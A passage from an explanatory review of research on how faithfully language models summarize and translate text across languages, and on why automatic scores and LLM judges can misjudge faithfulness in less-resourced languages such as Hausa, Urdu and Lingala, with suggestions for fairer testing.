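| Phi-4 14B | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The two small models omitted many of the middle speakers completely. GPT-5 came closest to covering all speakers equally. All five models are more than a year old, so current ones may do better, but models of similar age can differ greatly, as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 did.

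When one version of the prompt told the models to give equal attention to all speakers, the bias toward certain parts of the debate stayed about the same. In GPT-5, the instruction even lowered the predicted score of a middle speaker from 0.42 to 0.28. Cunningham and colleagues don't explain the drop, but GPT-5 may have mentioned each person more briefly and vaguely.

Hierarchical summarization worked better. For each speech, the model filled in a form with a headline, the issue, the speaker's position, arguments and proposals, and two or three quotations. In the version shown in the table, it then summarized the issues, positions, arguments and proposals separately across all speeches, and merged these summaries into the final text. Scores for middle speakers rose with every model, partly in exchange for lower scores for early speakers. With Claude Sonnet 4, the first speaker's score fell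 from 0.46 to 0.38.

### Is there a penalty for smaller languages?

Cunningham and colleagues sorted the Parliament's languages into four groups by the number of Wikipedia articles in each. They report that speakers of lower-resource languages were represented less faithfully across all the models. The difference was clearest in Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. For speeches in the middle of a debate, it was undetectable in Phi-4 and Gemma 3, whose scores were already too low to fall much further.

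The researchers expected the penalty to disappear when the models worked from official English translations, but it remained. They suggest that the official translations may have lost meaning because the Parliament often translated through a pivot language. Any loss would carry over into the summary. Hierarchical summarization, which lets a model process one speech in one language at a time, didn't generally remove the penalty either, although it helped speakers of medium-resource languages when the model was Haiku.

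The scoring method may be a simpler explanation. In both versions, the researchers compared an English reconstruction with the speech in its original language. An English speech was therefore compared with text in the same language, while an Estonian speech would be compared with English text, using an embedding model that may represent Estonian poorly. A perfect English summary of the Estonian speech could then score lower than an equally good summary of the English one. The penalty would be the same whichever transcript the model had used, and changing the summarization method would not remove it.

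The researchers acknowledge that multilingual embedding models are limited and that they had few speeches in the smaller languages. They could test whether the measurement contributes to the lower scores by scoring each official English translation, which they already have, against its original speech. If these complete translations also score lower for smaller languages, part of the gap comes from the measurement. If they score about the same in every language, the summaries themselves are much more likely to be worse for speakers of smaller languages.

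The study is therefore strong evidence that models can leave people out because of when they spoke, and weaker evidence that they do so because of language. Official European Union languages also have advantages that Lingala and Quechua lack, including many professionally translated documents. A summary of a village meeting in Quechua could be worse, but the study doesn't test that.

The Claude models also gave fuller accounts of speeches by left-of-center parties than of others. Phi-4 did the same once hierarchical summarization had reduced its tendency to omit the middle of the debate. The summaries differed mainly in how much of a speech they included, not in how often they misrepresented it. Lerner and Yvon found a different pattern in translations of European Parliament speeches, where speeches by the mainstream groups on both sides were translated best. A summary made from machine translations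 could combine both effects.

### How often English summaries change tone

Summaries can also change a text's tone when no second language is involved. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarize 1,000 American news interviews and 1,000 Amazon electronics reviews, all in English. GPT-4o-mini labeled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the two labels differed in 21.86% of cases on average.

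In one example, a customer called a Samsung tablet "fun" and "useful" and said they still enjoyed it most of the time, but was returning it for lack of storage. GPT-3.5's summary kept the good range of apps, the storage problem and the return. It dropped the line about still enjoying the tablet, and the sentiment label changed from neutral to negative. Everything in the summary was true, but the omission changed the framing.

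The four models (GPT-3.5, two small versions of Llama 3 and Phi-3-mini) are well behind current ones. The rate varied from 14.5% to 34.5% on reviews and from 21.9% to 26.2% on interviews.

Errors in the labels could account for much of this. When Alessa and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on 500 reviews, its label matched the customer's star rating 92% of the time. If it mislabeled 8% of texts, and its errors on sources and summaries were independent, the two labels would disagree about 15% of the time even if no summary changed the tone. Three of the four models had rates between 14.5% and 16% on reviews. The real effect of labeling errors is probably smaller, because GPT-4o-mini is likely to mislabel a mixed review and its summary in the same way, and some customers' star ratings don't match what they wrote. Even so, 21.86% is better treated as an upper estimate for these models than as the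 share of summaries that misled someone.

The direction of the changes depended on the kind of text. GPT-3.5 moved 11.3% of the reviews from positive or negative to neutral and only 3.1% the other way. It moved 112 of 1,000 interviews from negative to neutral and 86 the other way. By the sign test, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. Phi-3-mini's split of 131 to 73 was far too uneven to be chance. There is good evidence that these models shifted English product reviews toward neutral, but for news interviews the evidence is strong for only one of the four models.

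Telling models not to change the tone helped one model but made another worse. With such an instruction, Phi-3-mini's rate of tone changes on reviews fell from 34.5% to 25.5%, while Llama 3.2 3B's rose from 14.9% to 24.0%. Llama 3 8B's rate changed little, going from 14.5% to 15.2% on reviews and from 21.9% to 21.0% on interviews.

A study of summaries of Urdu or Swahili texts needs an English baseline like this one. If a model changed the tone in 30% of its English summaries of Urdu articles and 22% of its summaries of matching English articles, the language could account for at most eight percentage points. Even that difference could come from the labeler. If it labeled 92% of English texts correctly but only 80% of Urdu ones, and its errors were independent, an Urdu article and an English summary with the same tone would get different labels about 25% of the time, compared with about 15%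 for two English texts.

### Urdu newspaper archives

The most direct study of the problem, *Lost in Translation* (2026), concerns historians of Pakistan, who use AI summaries to search large newspaper archives. It is a conference abstract from the International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions and is unrelated to the round-trip benchmark of the same name. It covers 120 Urdu articles from 1947 onward about religion, regional politics, and relations between civilians and the military, and three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.

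The abstract lists four kinds of distortion:

- omission of politically or religiously relevant information
- loss of cultural meaning that the Urdu wording carries
- factual errors
- reversal of the article's judgment, so that criticism becomes approval or the other way round

A reversal would do the most damage to a historian's work. Suppose an editorial opens with the army's case for taking power and then spends four paragraphs attacking it. A summary that concentrates on the opening would present the army's case as the newspaper's own view. In the English experiment, too, summaries tended to resemble the beginning of a text more than its middle or end.

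It is unclear how much of the Urdu study is complete. The abstract says that the articles "will be analyzed", but it also describes the four distortions as already noted and reports much higher rates in articles from before 1990. It gives no figures, so a reader cannot tell whether reversals affected two articles or 60. The researchers also chose the articles purposely rather than at random, so even exact rates would describe this sample and not the archives as a whole.

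The abstract attributes the worse results for older articles to a lack of early Urdu journalism in the training data and to errors in optical character recognition (OCR), which turns scanned pages into text. Both causes are plausible. In Urdu script, "dua" (prayer) and "dagha" (betrayal) differ by a single dot, which a scan of old newsprint can easily lose. But OCR errors would damage a summary even if the model understood Urdu perfectly.

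Someone could separate the two causes by typing out a sample of the old articles and having the models summarize both the typed and scanned versions. If the typed versions produced much better summaries, archives should spend on better scans. Otherwise, the problem would lie with the models. Scanned articles from English-language Pakistani newspapers of the same years would provide another comparison, because they would cover many of the same topics in a different language.

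### The language of the instruction

A summary might also change when only the language of the instruction changes. Roya Pakzad, a former senior fellow at the Mozilla Foundation, discusses multilingual summarization in the essay *Don't Trust the Salt* (2026). A related Mozilla.ai post, *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, builds on Pakzad's earlier evaluations and notes that models often give different or even conflicting answers depending on the language of the question.

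Nemkova and colleagues found that the accuracy of the stronger models barely changed when the instructions were in Lingala or Burmese. But the task was only to identify whether a text mentioned a human rights violation, and a summary leaves far more room for variation. Two summaries of a report on a crackdown could both mention the arrests, but one could open with them and the other with the government's account of public order.

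To test whether the language of an instruction changes a summary, researchers could give a model an English human rights report and an instruction to summarize it in English, with the instruction professionally translated into several languages. They would need many summaries for each translation, because two summaries from the same instruction will differ. The instruction's language matters only if summaries from different translations differ more than summaries from the same one.

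### Nearly equal scores in ten languages

The most reassuring figures come from Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving What Matters*, a paper from the software company ServiceNow. Three models summarized text from screenshots in what the paper counts as ten languages, and an LLM judge scored each summary for faithfulness from 1 to 10:

| Model | English | Average of the other languages |
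|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.73 | 9.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.67 | 9.63 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 9.57 | 9.55 |

A separate score for invented content was at least 9.95 in every language tested. If these figures applied to all languages, there would be little reason to worry about summaries of Urdu texts.

The other languages were Dutch, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Spanish and two varieties of Portuguese. All of them have plenty of text, so the result doesn't show whether models summarize Urdu or Lingala faithfully.

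The texts were also short and simple. A typical one has 108 words about which apps may use a computer's camera. It contains no dispute, no testimony and no long middle section for a model to skip. Professional translators produced the other versions from English, so those versions would contain few distinctions that English doesn't make. A Japanese user's own complaint about the camera settings might be harder to summarize than a Japanese translation of an American settings page.

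The scores are also hard to interpret. Fahimi and colleagues present them as evidence that LLM judges give nearly everything top marks, not that the summaries are equally good. On a set of English contracts, the judge gave GPT-4o 0.95 out of 1 for faithfulness and GPT-4.1 mini 0.97. In a more detailed check, GPT-4o's summaries kept 14% of the facts about people, organizations and other entities in the contracts, and GPT-4.1 mini's kept 46%. A summary can therefore score almost perfectly for faithfulness while leaving out most of what a reader might need.

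The small gaps in the table may still mean something. With three models and three sets of screenshots, English had the highest or joint-highest faithfulness score in seven of the nine combinations. If the ten versions were equal, English should have come first in only about one. Either the summaries were slightly better in English or the judge slightly favored English, and the scores cannot show which.

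## Why automatic scores can miss changes of meaning

An automatic score compares languages fairly only if it penalizes the same error equally in each. If an LLM judge misses mistakes in Hausa that it would catch in English, Hausa summaries will look more faithful than they are. Other kinds of scores fail differently, depending on what they compare.

### What each kind of score compares

Word-overlap scores count the wording that an output shares with a reference, meaning a human translation or summary of the same text. BLEU counts shared sequences of words, and chrF counts shared sequences of characters. ROUGE-L, common in tests of summaries, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. If that series has *L* words, the output has *c* words and the reference has *r*, the score is

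*F* = 2*L* / (*c* + *r*)

Suppose the reference is "The soldiers did not enter the village on Friday." An output that drops "not" shares eight words with it and scores 2 × 8 / (8 + 9), or 0.94. "On Friday, no troops went into the village" is correct but scores only 0.24.

Embedding scores can count "troops" and "soldiers" as similar. BERTScore, for example, pairs each word in the output with the word in the reference whose embedding is closest. But "The police attacked the protesters" and "The protesters attacked the police" contain the same words, so every word has a close match even though the attacker and the victim are swapped.

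Learned metrics are trained to predict how people would rate a translation. In COMET, a widely used one, an underlying model converts the source, the output and the reference (which some versions leave out) into embeddings, and further layers turn these into a score. COMET can learn that a missing "not" is a serious error, but only in languages that the underlying model represents well. If that model hasn't learned that "ha" negates a Swahili verb, "watakuja" (they will come) could score almost as well as "hawatakuja" as a translation of "They will not come."

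An LLM judge grades an output using the source and written instructions, and can explain its grade. But it may misread the source in the same way as the model it is grading. Suppose a Somali columnist writes sarcastically that closing the clinic was a brilliant decision, and a summary says the columnist supports the closure. A judge that misses the sarcasm will approve the summary.

### Human ratings in African languages

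Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SSA-COMET*, collected more than 63,000 human ratings of translations into 13 African languages. Bilingual native speakers rated from 0 to 100 how much of the meaning each translation kept. The researchers then tested how closely various scores ranked the translations in the same order as people did. The table gives rank correlations for the average of ten languages and for three of them:

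| Score | Average | Hausa | Kikuyu | Emakhuwa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.342 | 0.405 | 0.263 | 0.198 |
| BLEU | 0.374 | 0.312 | 0.505 | 0.181 |
| chrF++ (chrF plus word sequences) | 0.486 | 0.402 | 0.599 | 0.414 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 0.625 | 0.471 | 0.735 | 0.487 |
| SSA-COMET | 0.626 | 0.502 | 0.765 | 0.327 |

COMET-22 did worse on average than BLEU, which only counts matching words. *AfriScience-MT* (2026) attributes COMET's weakness in African languages to its training ratings, which come largely from European languages.

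The comparison probably makes the overlap scores look better than they are, though. While cleaning their data, Li and colleagues removed translations that ranked in the top fifth by human rating and the bottom fifth by chrF, or the other way round. Some of those human ratings were no doubt careless, but others may have been correct where chrF was wrong. *Leveraging the Cross-Domain & Cross-Linguistic Corpus for Low Resource NMT* (2025) provides separate evidence for chrF++. Experts rated 1,000 translations to and from Bhili, an Indian language, and chrF++ again matched human ratings most closely in both directions.

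The low figures for Hausa may reflect disagreement between the human raters rather than bad automatic scores. When two people rated the same 300 Hausa translations, their ratings had a correlation of 0.476, so SSA-COMET agreed with the raters about as well as they agreed with each other. The correlation between raters was 0.776 for Kikuyu and 0.339 for Lingala. The Lingala figure was too low for the researchers to use the language as a test, so the study can't show which automatic score works best for it.

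SSA-COMET is a version of COMET that Li and colleagues trained on their new ratings. Its gains were large in Kikuyu, Twi and Wolof but small in Emakhuwa, a Mozambican language that its underlying model was not trained on. Gemini did better in Emakhuwa, but its prompt included five human-rated translations. Without such examples, LLM judges did much worse. Both of the best methods therefore need human ratings in the language, and few languages have many. According to *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* (2025), a standard collection of ratings includes only four Indian languages, while the paper's own ratings cover 13.

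Using two kinds of score together can expose some failures. *AfriScience-MT* reports chrF alongside SSA-COMET because COMET can give high scores to fluent text in the wrong language. If a model wrote Spanish instead of Quechua, its chrF score would be low because the output would share few character sequences with a Quechua reference. A high COMET score alongside a low chrF score would therefore be a warning.

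### The same errors can get different scores

A COMET score of 80 may not mean the same thing in Sinhala as in French. To test this, *XQ-MEval* (2026) started with 102 English sentences and their professional translations into nine languages. GPT-4o inserted serious errors into the translations, such as an omission or a mistranslated phrase, and native speakers rejected the ones that hadn't worked. *XQ-MEval* then combined the remaining errors to make translations with up to five errors each.

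Automatic scores can differ between languages even when translations have the same number of serious errors. For translations with three serious errors, the average score from xCOMET, a version of COMET that also marks errors, was 55.5 out of 100 in Chinese and 49.2 in Japanese. Scores in Lao, Sinhala and German differed even more from the rest. The differences between languages also grew as the number of errors increased. For COMET, the standard deviation across the nine languages was 2.5% of the average score with one error and 7.6% with five.

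The paper's remedy is to rescale each language separately:

*z* = (score − *μ*) / *σ*

where *μ* is the average score in that language for a set of translations with known errors, and *σ* is their standard deviation. Across all nine languages, this raised the correlation between COMET's scores and the number of errors in individual translations from 0.42 to 0.48. The gain is modest, and someone has to prepare the set of known errors in every language. The inserted errors are also artificial, and only one person checked them in Lao, Sinhala and Vietnamese.

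### How missed errors can make Hausa look better

LLM judges often give a verdict instead of a score, such as whether a summary contains a serious error. Suppose a model writes 1,000 summaries in English and 1,000 in Hausa, and 20% of each set contain serious errors. The judge catches 90% of the errors in English but only 50% in Hausa. It also raises a false alarm on 5% of the good summaries in each language:

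| | English | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with serious errors | 200 | 200 |
| Errors the judge catches | 180 | 100 |
| False alarms among the other 800 | 40 | 40 |
| Total the judge reports | 220 (22%) | 140 (14%) |

The model is equally reliable in both languages, but the last row makes it look better in Hausa. The same judge could also hide a real problem. If it reported 22% in both languages, about 38% of the Hausa summaries would have serious errors, almost twice the share in the other language.

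Anyone who knows how often the judge is wrong can correct for this. Let *θ* be the true error rate, *s* the share of errors that the judge catches and *f* its false-alarm rate. The rate it reports, *p*, combines the errors it catches with its false alarms:

*p* = *sθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves an equation of this form for the true rate, which gives

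*θ* = (*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

For English, this is (0.22 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 20%. For Hausa, it is (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.50 − 0.05), also 20%. The method comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen and also applies to medical screening tests, which miss some cases and raise some false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges and adds a formula for the margin of error.

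### How many human labels the correction needs

The correction requires people to label some outputs in each language, because labels in English can't show how accurate the judge is in Hausa. The outputs people mark as wrong show how many errors the judge catches, and the outputs they mark as right show how often it flags a correct one.

Suppose people check 500 summaries in each language and find serious errors in 100. These human labels alone would give an error rate with a 95% margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. Even if the judge then graded an unlimited number of further summaries, the corrected error rate from Lee and colleagues' formula would have a margin of about 2.4 points in English and 5.8 in Hausa. The judge makes the English estimate more precise, but for Hausa it would be better to use only the human labels.

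Correcting a weak judge's scores could still be worthwhile if the same labels could be reused for many models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing them assumes the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes at the same rates on every model's output. That assumption would fail if a newer model made fewer crude errors and more subtle ones, which the judge would be more likely to miss.

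The paper also warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is barely better than chance. If a judge caught 10% of errors and raised false alarms on 5% of good summaries, the formula would divide by 0.05, so a change of one percentage point in the reported rate would move the corrected rate by 20 points.

### Judges often go unchecked in smaller languages

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used LLM judges in multilingual or low-resource work. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in at least one language, which in some cases was English, where the judge's reliability was least in doubt. Eight papers made no such comparison, including three that used the judge on less-resourced languages. No paper covered an Indigenous language of the Americas, so the review offers no evidence on Quechua or K'iche'.

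Fifteen of the 33 papers relied on a single family of judge models. This is risky because models can favor their own output. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found this bias with summaries in English and Chinese. If only a few models can write a language, the judge is more likely to be grading its own output or that of a closely related model.

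The review also cites evidence that judges are less reliable in smaller languages. In one study of 25 languages, the average consistency of judges' verdicts was about 0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it was especially poor in less-resourced languages. Another study found that GPT-4 gave higher scores than people did when human opinions differed, mostly in less-resourced languages and those with non-Latin scripts. This kind of leniency makes Hausa look better in the example.

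These studies tested older models, and a stronger judge may do better. But *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) concludes that for each language, developers need to check both the judge and how they prompt it.

### Two judges disagree about Bangla summaries

In *Reliability-Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low-Resource Abstractive Summarization* (Sumit, Roy and colleagues, 2026), two models graded the same 1,000 Bangla news summaries written by a small model. GPT-5.2 found hallucinations in none of them, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found hallucinations in 25.5%. Their average scores for how much of each article the summaries covered were close, at 6.46 and 6.26 out of 10, but their faithfulness scores differed much more, at 9.64 and 7.82. With GPT-5.2 as the only judge, the study would have reported no hallucinations.

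Five annotators then checked 200 summaries without knowing which judge had given which verdict. The judges had disagreed on half of these. For that half, the annotators' verdicts matched Claude's in 84% of cases and GPT-5.2's in 38%. (These add up to more than 100%, so the annotators must have accepted both verdicts in some cases.) On whether a summary contained a hallucination, the annotators matched Claude 82% of the time and GPT-5.2 41%. GPT-5.2 had found no hallucinations, so the annotators must have found them in the other 59%.

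That 59% doesn't apply to all 1,000 summaries, because the sample was chosen to include many disagreements. The true rate could be higher or lower than Claude's 25.5%. The annotators were co-authors of the paper, though they worked blind.

The check shows that GPT-5.2 was too lenient with the Bangla summaries, but not that the language was the reason. It might be just as lenient with English summaries, which the researchers didn't test. Equal leniency in every language would inflate all the scores, while leniency only in Bangla would inflate the Bangla scores and so distort the comparison with other languages.

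### The same policy in English and Farsi

An automatic evaluator's instructions can also affect its grades. In the Mozilla.ai test in *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, three chatbots answered 30 questions about seeking asylum, each in English and Farsi. Three automatic evaluators then graded every answer twice, once under a policy written in English and once under the same policy in Farsi. The grades should have been the same both times.

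The evaluator Glider changed its score by at least two points on a five-point scale for 36% to 53% of answers, depending on the chatbot. FlowJudge did so for at most 3.3%. GPT-5-nano, which graded answers only as pass or fail, changed its grade for 10% to 21%. Some of these changes may be random, because a model can grade the same answer differently a second time. Mozilla.ai ran GPT-5-nano three times and averaged the results, but ran the other two evaluators only once.

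FlowJudge's consistency didn't make it accurate. The table compares its average scores under the English policy with those of a human annotator, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Chatbot | Human, English | Human, Farsi | FlowJudge, English | FlowJudge, Farsi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.53 | 4.31 | 4.83 | 4.72 |
| GPT-4o | 3.93 | 3.66 | 4.16 | 4.56 |
| Mistral Small | 4.10 | 3.55 | 4.20 | 4.65 |

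The annotator rated all three chatbots lower in Farsi, but FlowJudge rated GPT-4o and Mistral Small higher. The judge in the invented example similarly made Hausa look better than English.

The evidence is limited because one of the authors was the only annotator, each average covers about 30 answers, and the test used advice rather than translations or summaries. But it also showed that evaluators sometimes justified a grade with things that weren't in the answer. For instance, one of Glider's explanations cited the misuse of names and terms that the answer didn't contain. This happened more often when the policy or the answer was in Farsi, so a detailed explanation doesn't guarantee that the evaluator interpreted the text correctly.

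### Translated tests contain errors of their own

Developers often test models in many languages by translating an English test. If the translation changes the meaning of a question, a model can lose a point for correctly answering the translated version.

In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) examined popular English tests that DeepL had translated into 20 European languages. In one French question, "Wrong", a moral judgment, became "Faux", which means "untrue". In the Danish version of a science question, a shorter stopping distance became a shorter time. In a Slovenian arithmetic problem, feet became meters, which made the calculation invalid. In each example, a model answered the English question correctly and the translated one incorrectly.

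To estimate the overall effect, the researchers had several models mark translation errors, then compared eight other models' accuracy on questions with and without marked errors, taking into account whether each model could answer the English version. In the analysis, 63% of the translated answers were to questions where GPT-5.2 marked at least one error. Accuracy on those questions was about 6.8 percentage points lower, which amounts to a loss of roughly 4.3 points across the whole test. When other models marked the errors, the gap between questions with and without errors was between 5.6 and 7.5 points.

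These markings are imperfect. On 225 translated items checked by professional linguists, GPT-5.2 found only 44% of the passages the linguists had marked as errors, though it did better than the other automatic methods. The result is also a correlation, so some of the lower accuracy could come from questions that are hard both to translate and to answer.

Removing the estimated effect of translation errors barely changed the ranking of the eight models, because the errors lowered all their scores by similar amounts. A translated test may therefore still show which model is best in Danish, but it is less suitable for comparing a model's performance in Danish and another language. If 30% of questions had errors in one language and 80% in the other, and errors lowered the score on affected questions by 6.8 points, a model with equal ability in both would score 3.4 points lower in the second.

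All the languages in the study are official languages of the European Union, and translations into less-resourced languages probably contain more errors. But a 2024 study cited by Thellmann and colleagues found that machine-translated tests may still overestimate models' abilities, especially in less-resourced languages. One possible reason is that machine-translated questions use plainer and more predictable wording than native speakers do.

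### Training an evaluator without human labels

*Re-Evaluating Evaluation for Multilingual Summarization*, a pilot study from 2024, found that overlap scores, embedding scores and LLM judges were unreliable for summaries in English and even less reliable in Chinese and Indonesian. Researchers have since tried to train better judges. The main obstacle is the lack of summaries that people have labeled as faithful or unfaithful.

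In *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators*, Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues (2025) had a model make its own training examples. The model summarizes an article, rewrites the article to contradict the original, and summarizes the rewritten version. Sentences from the first summary count as faithful to the original article, and those from the second count as unfaithful. The model then judges each sentence and explains its verdict. The researchers keep only the explanations that lead to the expected verdict, train the model on them and repeat the process.

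They measured the results with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faithful texts that a judge accepts and the share of unfaithful ones that it rejects. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows two small models before and after training, with a much larger untrained model for comparison:

| Model | Average | Hindi | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 65.1 | 57.5 | 64.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained | 77.4 | 81.3 | 72.7 |
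| Gemma-2-9B | 75.6 | 69.1 | 72.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, trained | 78.5 | 81.4 | 72.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80.0 | 76.7 | 76.7 |

Both trained models beat the large one in Hindi, although the researchers had trained them only on English. Across all the models tested, training on English raised balanced accuracy by an average of 7.8 points, compared with 6.2 for a mixture of languages and 4.4 for Hindi alone. Adding a language to the training helped only if the model was already good at that language.

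Skill at detecting unfaithful summaries can carry over from English, which is encouraging for languages with few labels. But the model still has to understand the text, and the study covered only Arabic, English, French, German, Hindi, Italian and Spanish, so its results don't show whether the method would work in Hausa or Lingala. Even in Hindi, the trained models misjudged almost one text in five, so their error rates would still need correcting with human labels.

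Alfano and colleagues also tried translating everything into English before judging it. This usually lowered accuracy in German, Spanish and French, by up to 5.4 points. In Hindi it raised accuracy for all four models they tested, by 0.7 to 4.1 points, which suggests that translation helps when a judge is weak in the original language. Lingala might benefit even more, but only if the translation is good. If the translation of a Lingala report dropped a sentence about who fired the shots, a summary that also left this out would look complete to the judge.

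## How to test faithfulness across linguistic communities

Suppose a health agency wants to know whether a model translates patients' complaints into English as faithfully from Hausa as from French. A fair test has to give equally faithful translations equal scores, whichever language they came from. People who design exams and surveys call this requirement measurement invariance. *Position* (2025), a paper on how to test AI systems, uses a definition from 1993 that amounts to

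*F*(*X* | *ξ*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ*)

where *X* is the score, *ξ* is how faithful the translation really is, *g* is the source language and *F* is the probability distribution of scores. In words, once someone knows how faithful a translation is, knowing its source language shouldn't help them predict its score.

A weaker version, metric invariance, requires only that the same improvement raises the score by the same amount in every language. The starting points can differ, as with two bathroom scales when one always reads two kilograms too high. Either scale can track changes in one person's weight, but two people weighed on different scales can't be compared. Likewise, a score with only metric invariance is valid for comparing two models in Hausa, but not for comparing Hausa with French.

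### Equal averages can hide unequal errors

Common translation scores fail both versions. The table shows average scores from *XQ-MEval* for translations from English with known numbers of serious errors:

| Score and target language | One error | Three errors | Five errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| xCOMET, German | 91 | 74 | 55 |
| xCOMET, Sinhala | 70 | 37 | 20 |
| xCOMET, Lao | 64 | 36 | 21 |
| COMET, German | 87 | 76 | 64 |
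| COMET, Sinhala | 93 | 86 | 80 |
| COMET, Lao | 88 | 79 | 71 |

xCOMET gives German sentences with three serious errors a higher score than Sinhala sentences with one. A system with similar xCOMET averages in the two languages could therefore be making about three times as many serious errors in German. With COMET the bias runs the other way, and Sinhala sentences with five errors outscore German ones with three.

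LLM judges have a similar problem. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested eight automatic evaluators on the same chatbot answers in 23 languages. Four were LLM judges, whose average ratings differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages on a five-point scale. Hindi and Hebrew scored highest, while French, Italian and Spanish were near the bottom. The other four were reward models, which developers use to score answers during training. Their scores rose as a language's share of web text fell, with a correlation of −0.81. Translators may have tidied up some answers, which would raise scores without any bias, but the French and Italian answers were translations too.

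The usual test of an evaluator, whether it picks the better of two answers, would miss this. Most of the evaluators picked the better one more than 90% of the time, regardless of language. But when Zhou and colleagues applied the same passing score to every language, the share of answers that a reward model accepted differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages.

Averages can also hide what happens to individual texts. *Lost in Translation*, an October 2026 audit unrelated to the two other works of that name, measured social bias in ten models and eight languages. The average bias score was lower outside English, but the scores on individual items were just as far from neutral as in English. This can happen when biases in opposite directions cancel out. A model's score on an English item also only weakly predicted its score on the translation.

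A full statistical test of measurement invariance needs a lot of data. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses a practical check of whether a test supports the same conclusion when its language changes. The health agency could similarly check whether its conclusion about Hausa holds under a different scoring method.

### Texts that people wrote in the language

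The agency should start with complaints that patients wrote in Hausa, because complaints translated from English would probably be too easy. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) explains why for Hebrew, which packs a lot of information into word endings and usually leaves out vowels, so one written word can have several readings. A translator working from English may keep the English word order and make the meaning more explicit, which removes much of what makes Hebrew hard for a model. Machine translation would also add errors, especially in a language with little text, as *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) warns.

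Few test sets avoid translation entirely. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviewed 37 test sets, mostly for safety, and classed eight as fully native-authored. AfriHate (2025) is one of the best recent examples of original text in less-resourced languages, with about 75,000 items in 15 African languages. Its developers used keywords specific to each culture to find the items, and native speakers labeled them for hate speech. BengaliMoralBench (2026) has 3,000 scenarios written by 30 Bengali speakers on subjects such as good manners during power cuts. Neither set tests translation or summarization, but researchers could use the texts as sources for a test that does.

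Some translation test sets no longer start from English. For BOUQuET, the set that Alastruey and colleagues use, linguists wrote the original texts in eight other languages, including French, Hindi and Indonesian. It is now available in 275 languages. *COILD* (2026) has 2,000 sentences that experts translated from Hindi or Tamil into other Indian languages, including Bodo and Santali, and a second expert checked every translation. However, the Santali sentences in *COILD* are still translations from Hindi.

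*The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), a plan for testing two written forms of Oshiwambo in Namibia, starts from English, but about 30% of its 600 items paraphrase questions that people sent to a WhatsApp assistant. Personal details are removed, and no person contributes more than three items. The agency could copy both rules. The limit would help if a few patients write most of the complaints. For languages with little everyday writing online, *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a study of Icelandic, suggests school materials. Recorded speech transcribed by native speakers would be another source.

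The texts should stay private until the test to keep them out of training data. The model should also receive only the source text, a condition that the *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026) calls "blind" mode.

### Checking the language and marking changes

Before anyone grades the translations, the agency should check which language every source and output is in. Automatic language identifiers are less confident about less-resourced languages even when the text is good, so a single confidence cutoff would reject too much Hausa or let through too much bad French. Alastruey and colleagues set a separate cutoff for each language, using Bible verses whose language they knew. The agency should count an output in the wrong language as a failure, because discarding such outputs would make a model look better than it is, especially where it often switches languages.

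Two bilingual speakers then compare each translation with its source. They work separately and don't know whether a person or a machine wrote the translation. They mark every altered passage and record what kind of change it is, how serious it is and which way it goes. In this invented example, the first column gives the meaning of the Hausa:

| Source | Translation | Kind | Severity | Direction |
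|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse shouted at me | The nurse raised her voice | Substitution | Minor | Milder |
| twice | (missing) | Omission | Minor | Milder |
| and refused to give my son the medicine | and did not give my son the medicine | Substitution | Serious | Less blame |

The third change is serious because a reader might think the clinic had run out of medicine. The agency should decide which directions to record before anyone sees the translations, because anyone who checks enough directions will usually find a lean by chance. It can then apply the sign test to each direction it chose.

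### Asking readers the same questions

The marks show what changed but not whether the changes would mislead anyone. To find out, the agency can give the original complaint to Hausa readers and the translation to English readers, then ask both groups the same questions. Asking "Did the nurse refuse to give the medicine?" checks whether both groups understood the same fact. A question like "How sure is the writer that the nurse meant harm?" could reveal a change in framing even if the facts are all correct.

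Someone has to translate the questions too, and a question can become harder in translation. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, studied this with 102 models that answered 250 math problems in 11 languages. In the simplest formula they used, the chance of a correct answer is

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *b*))

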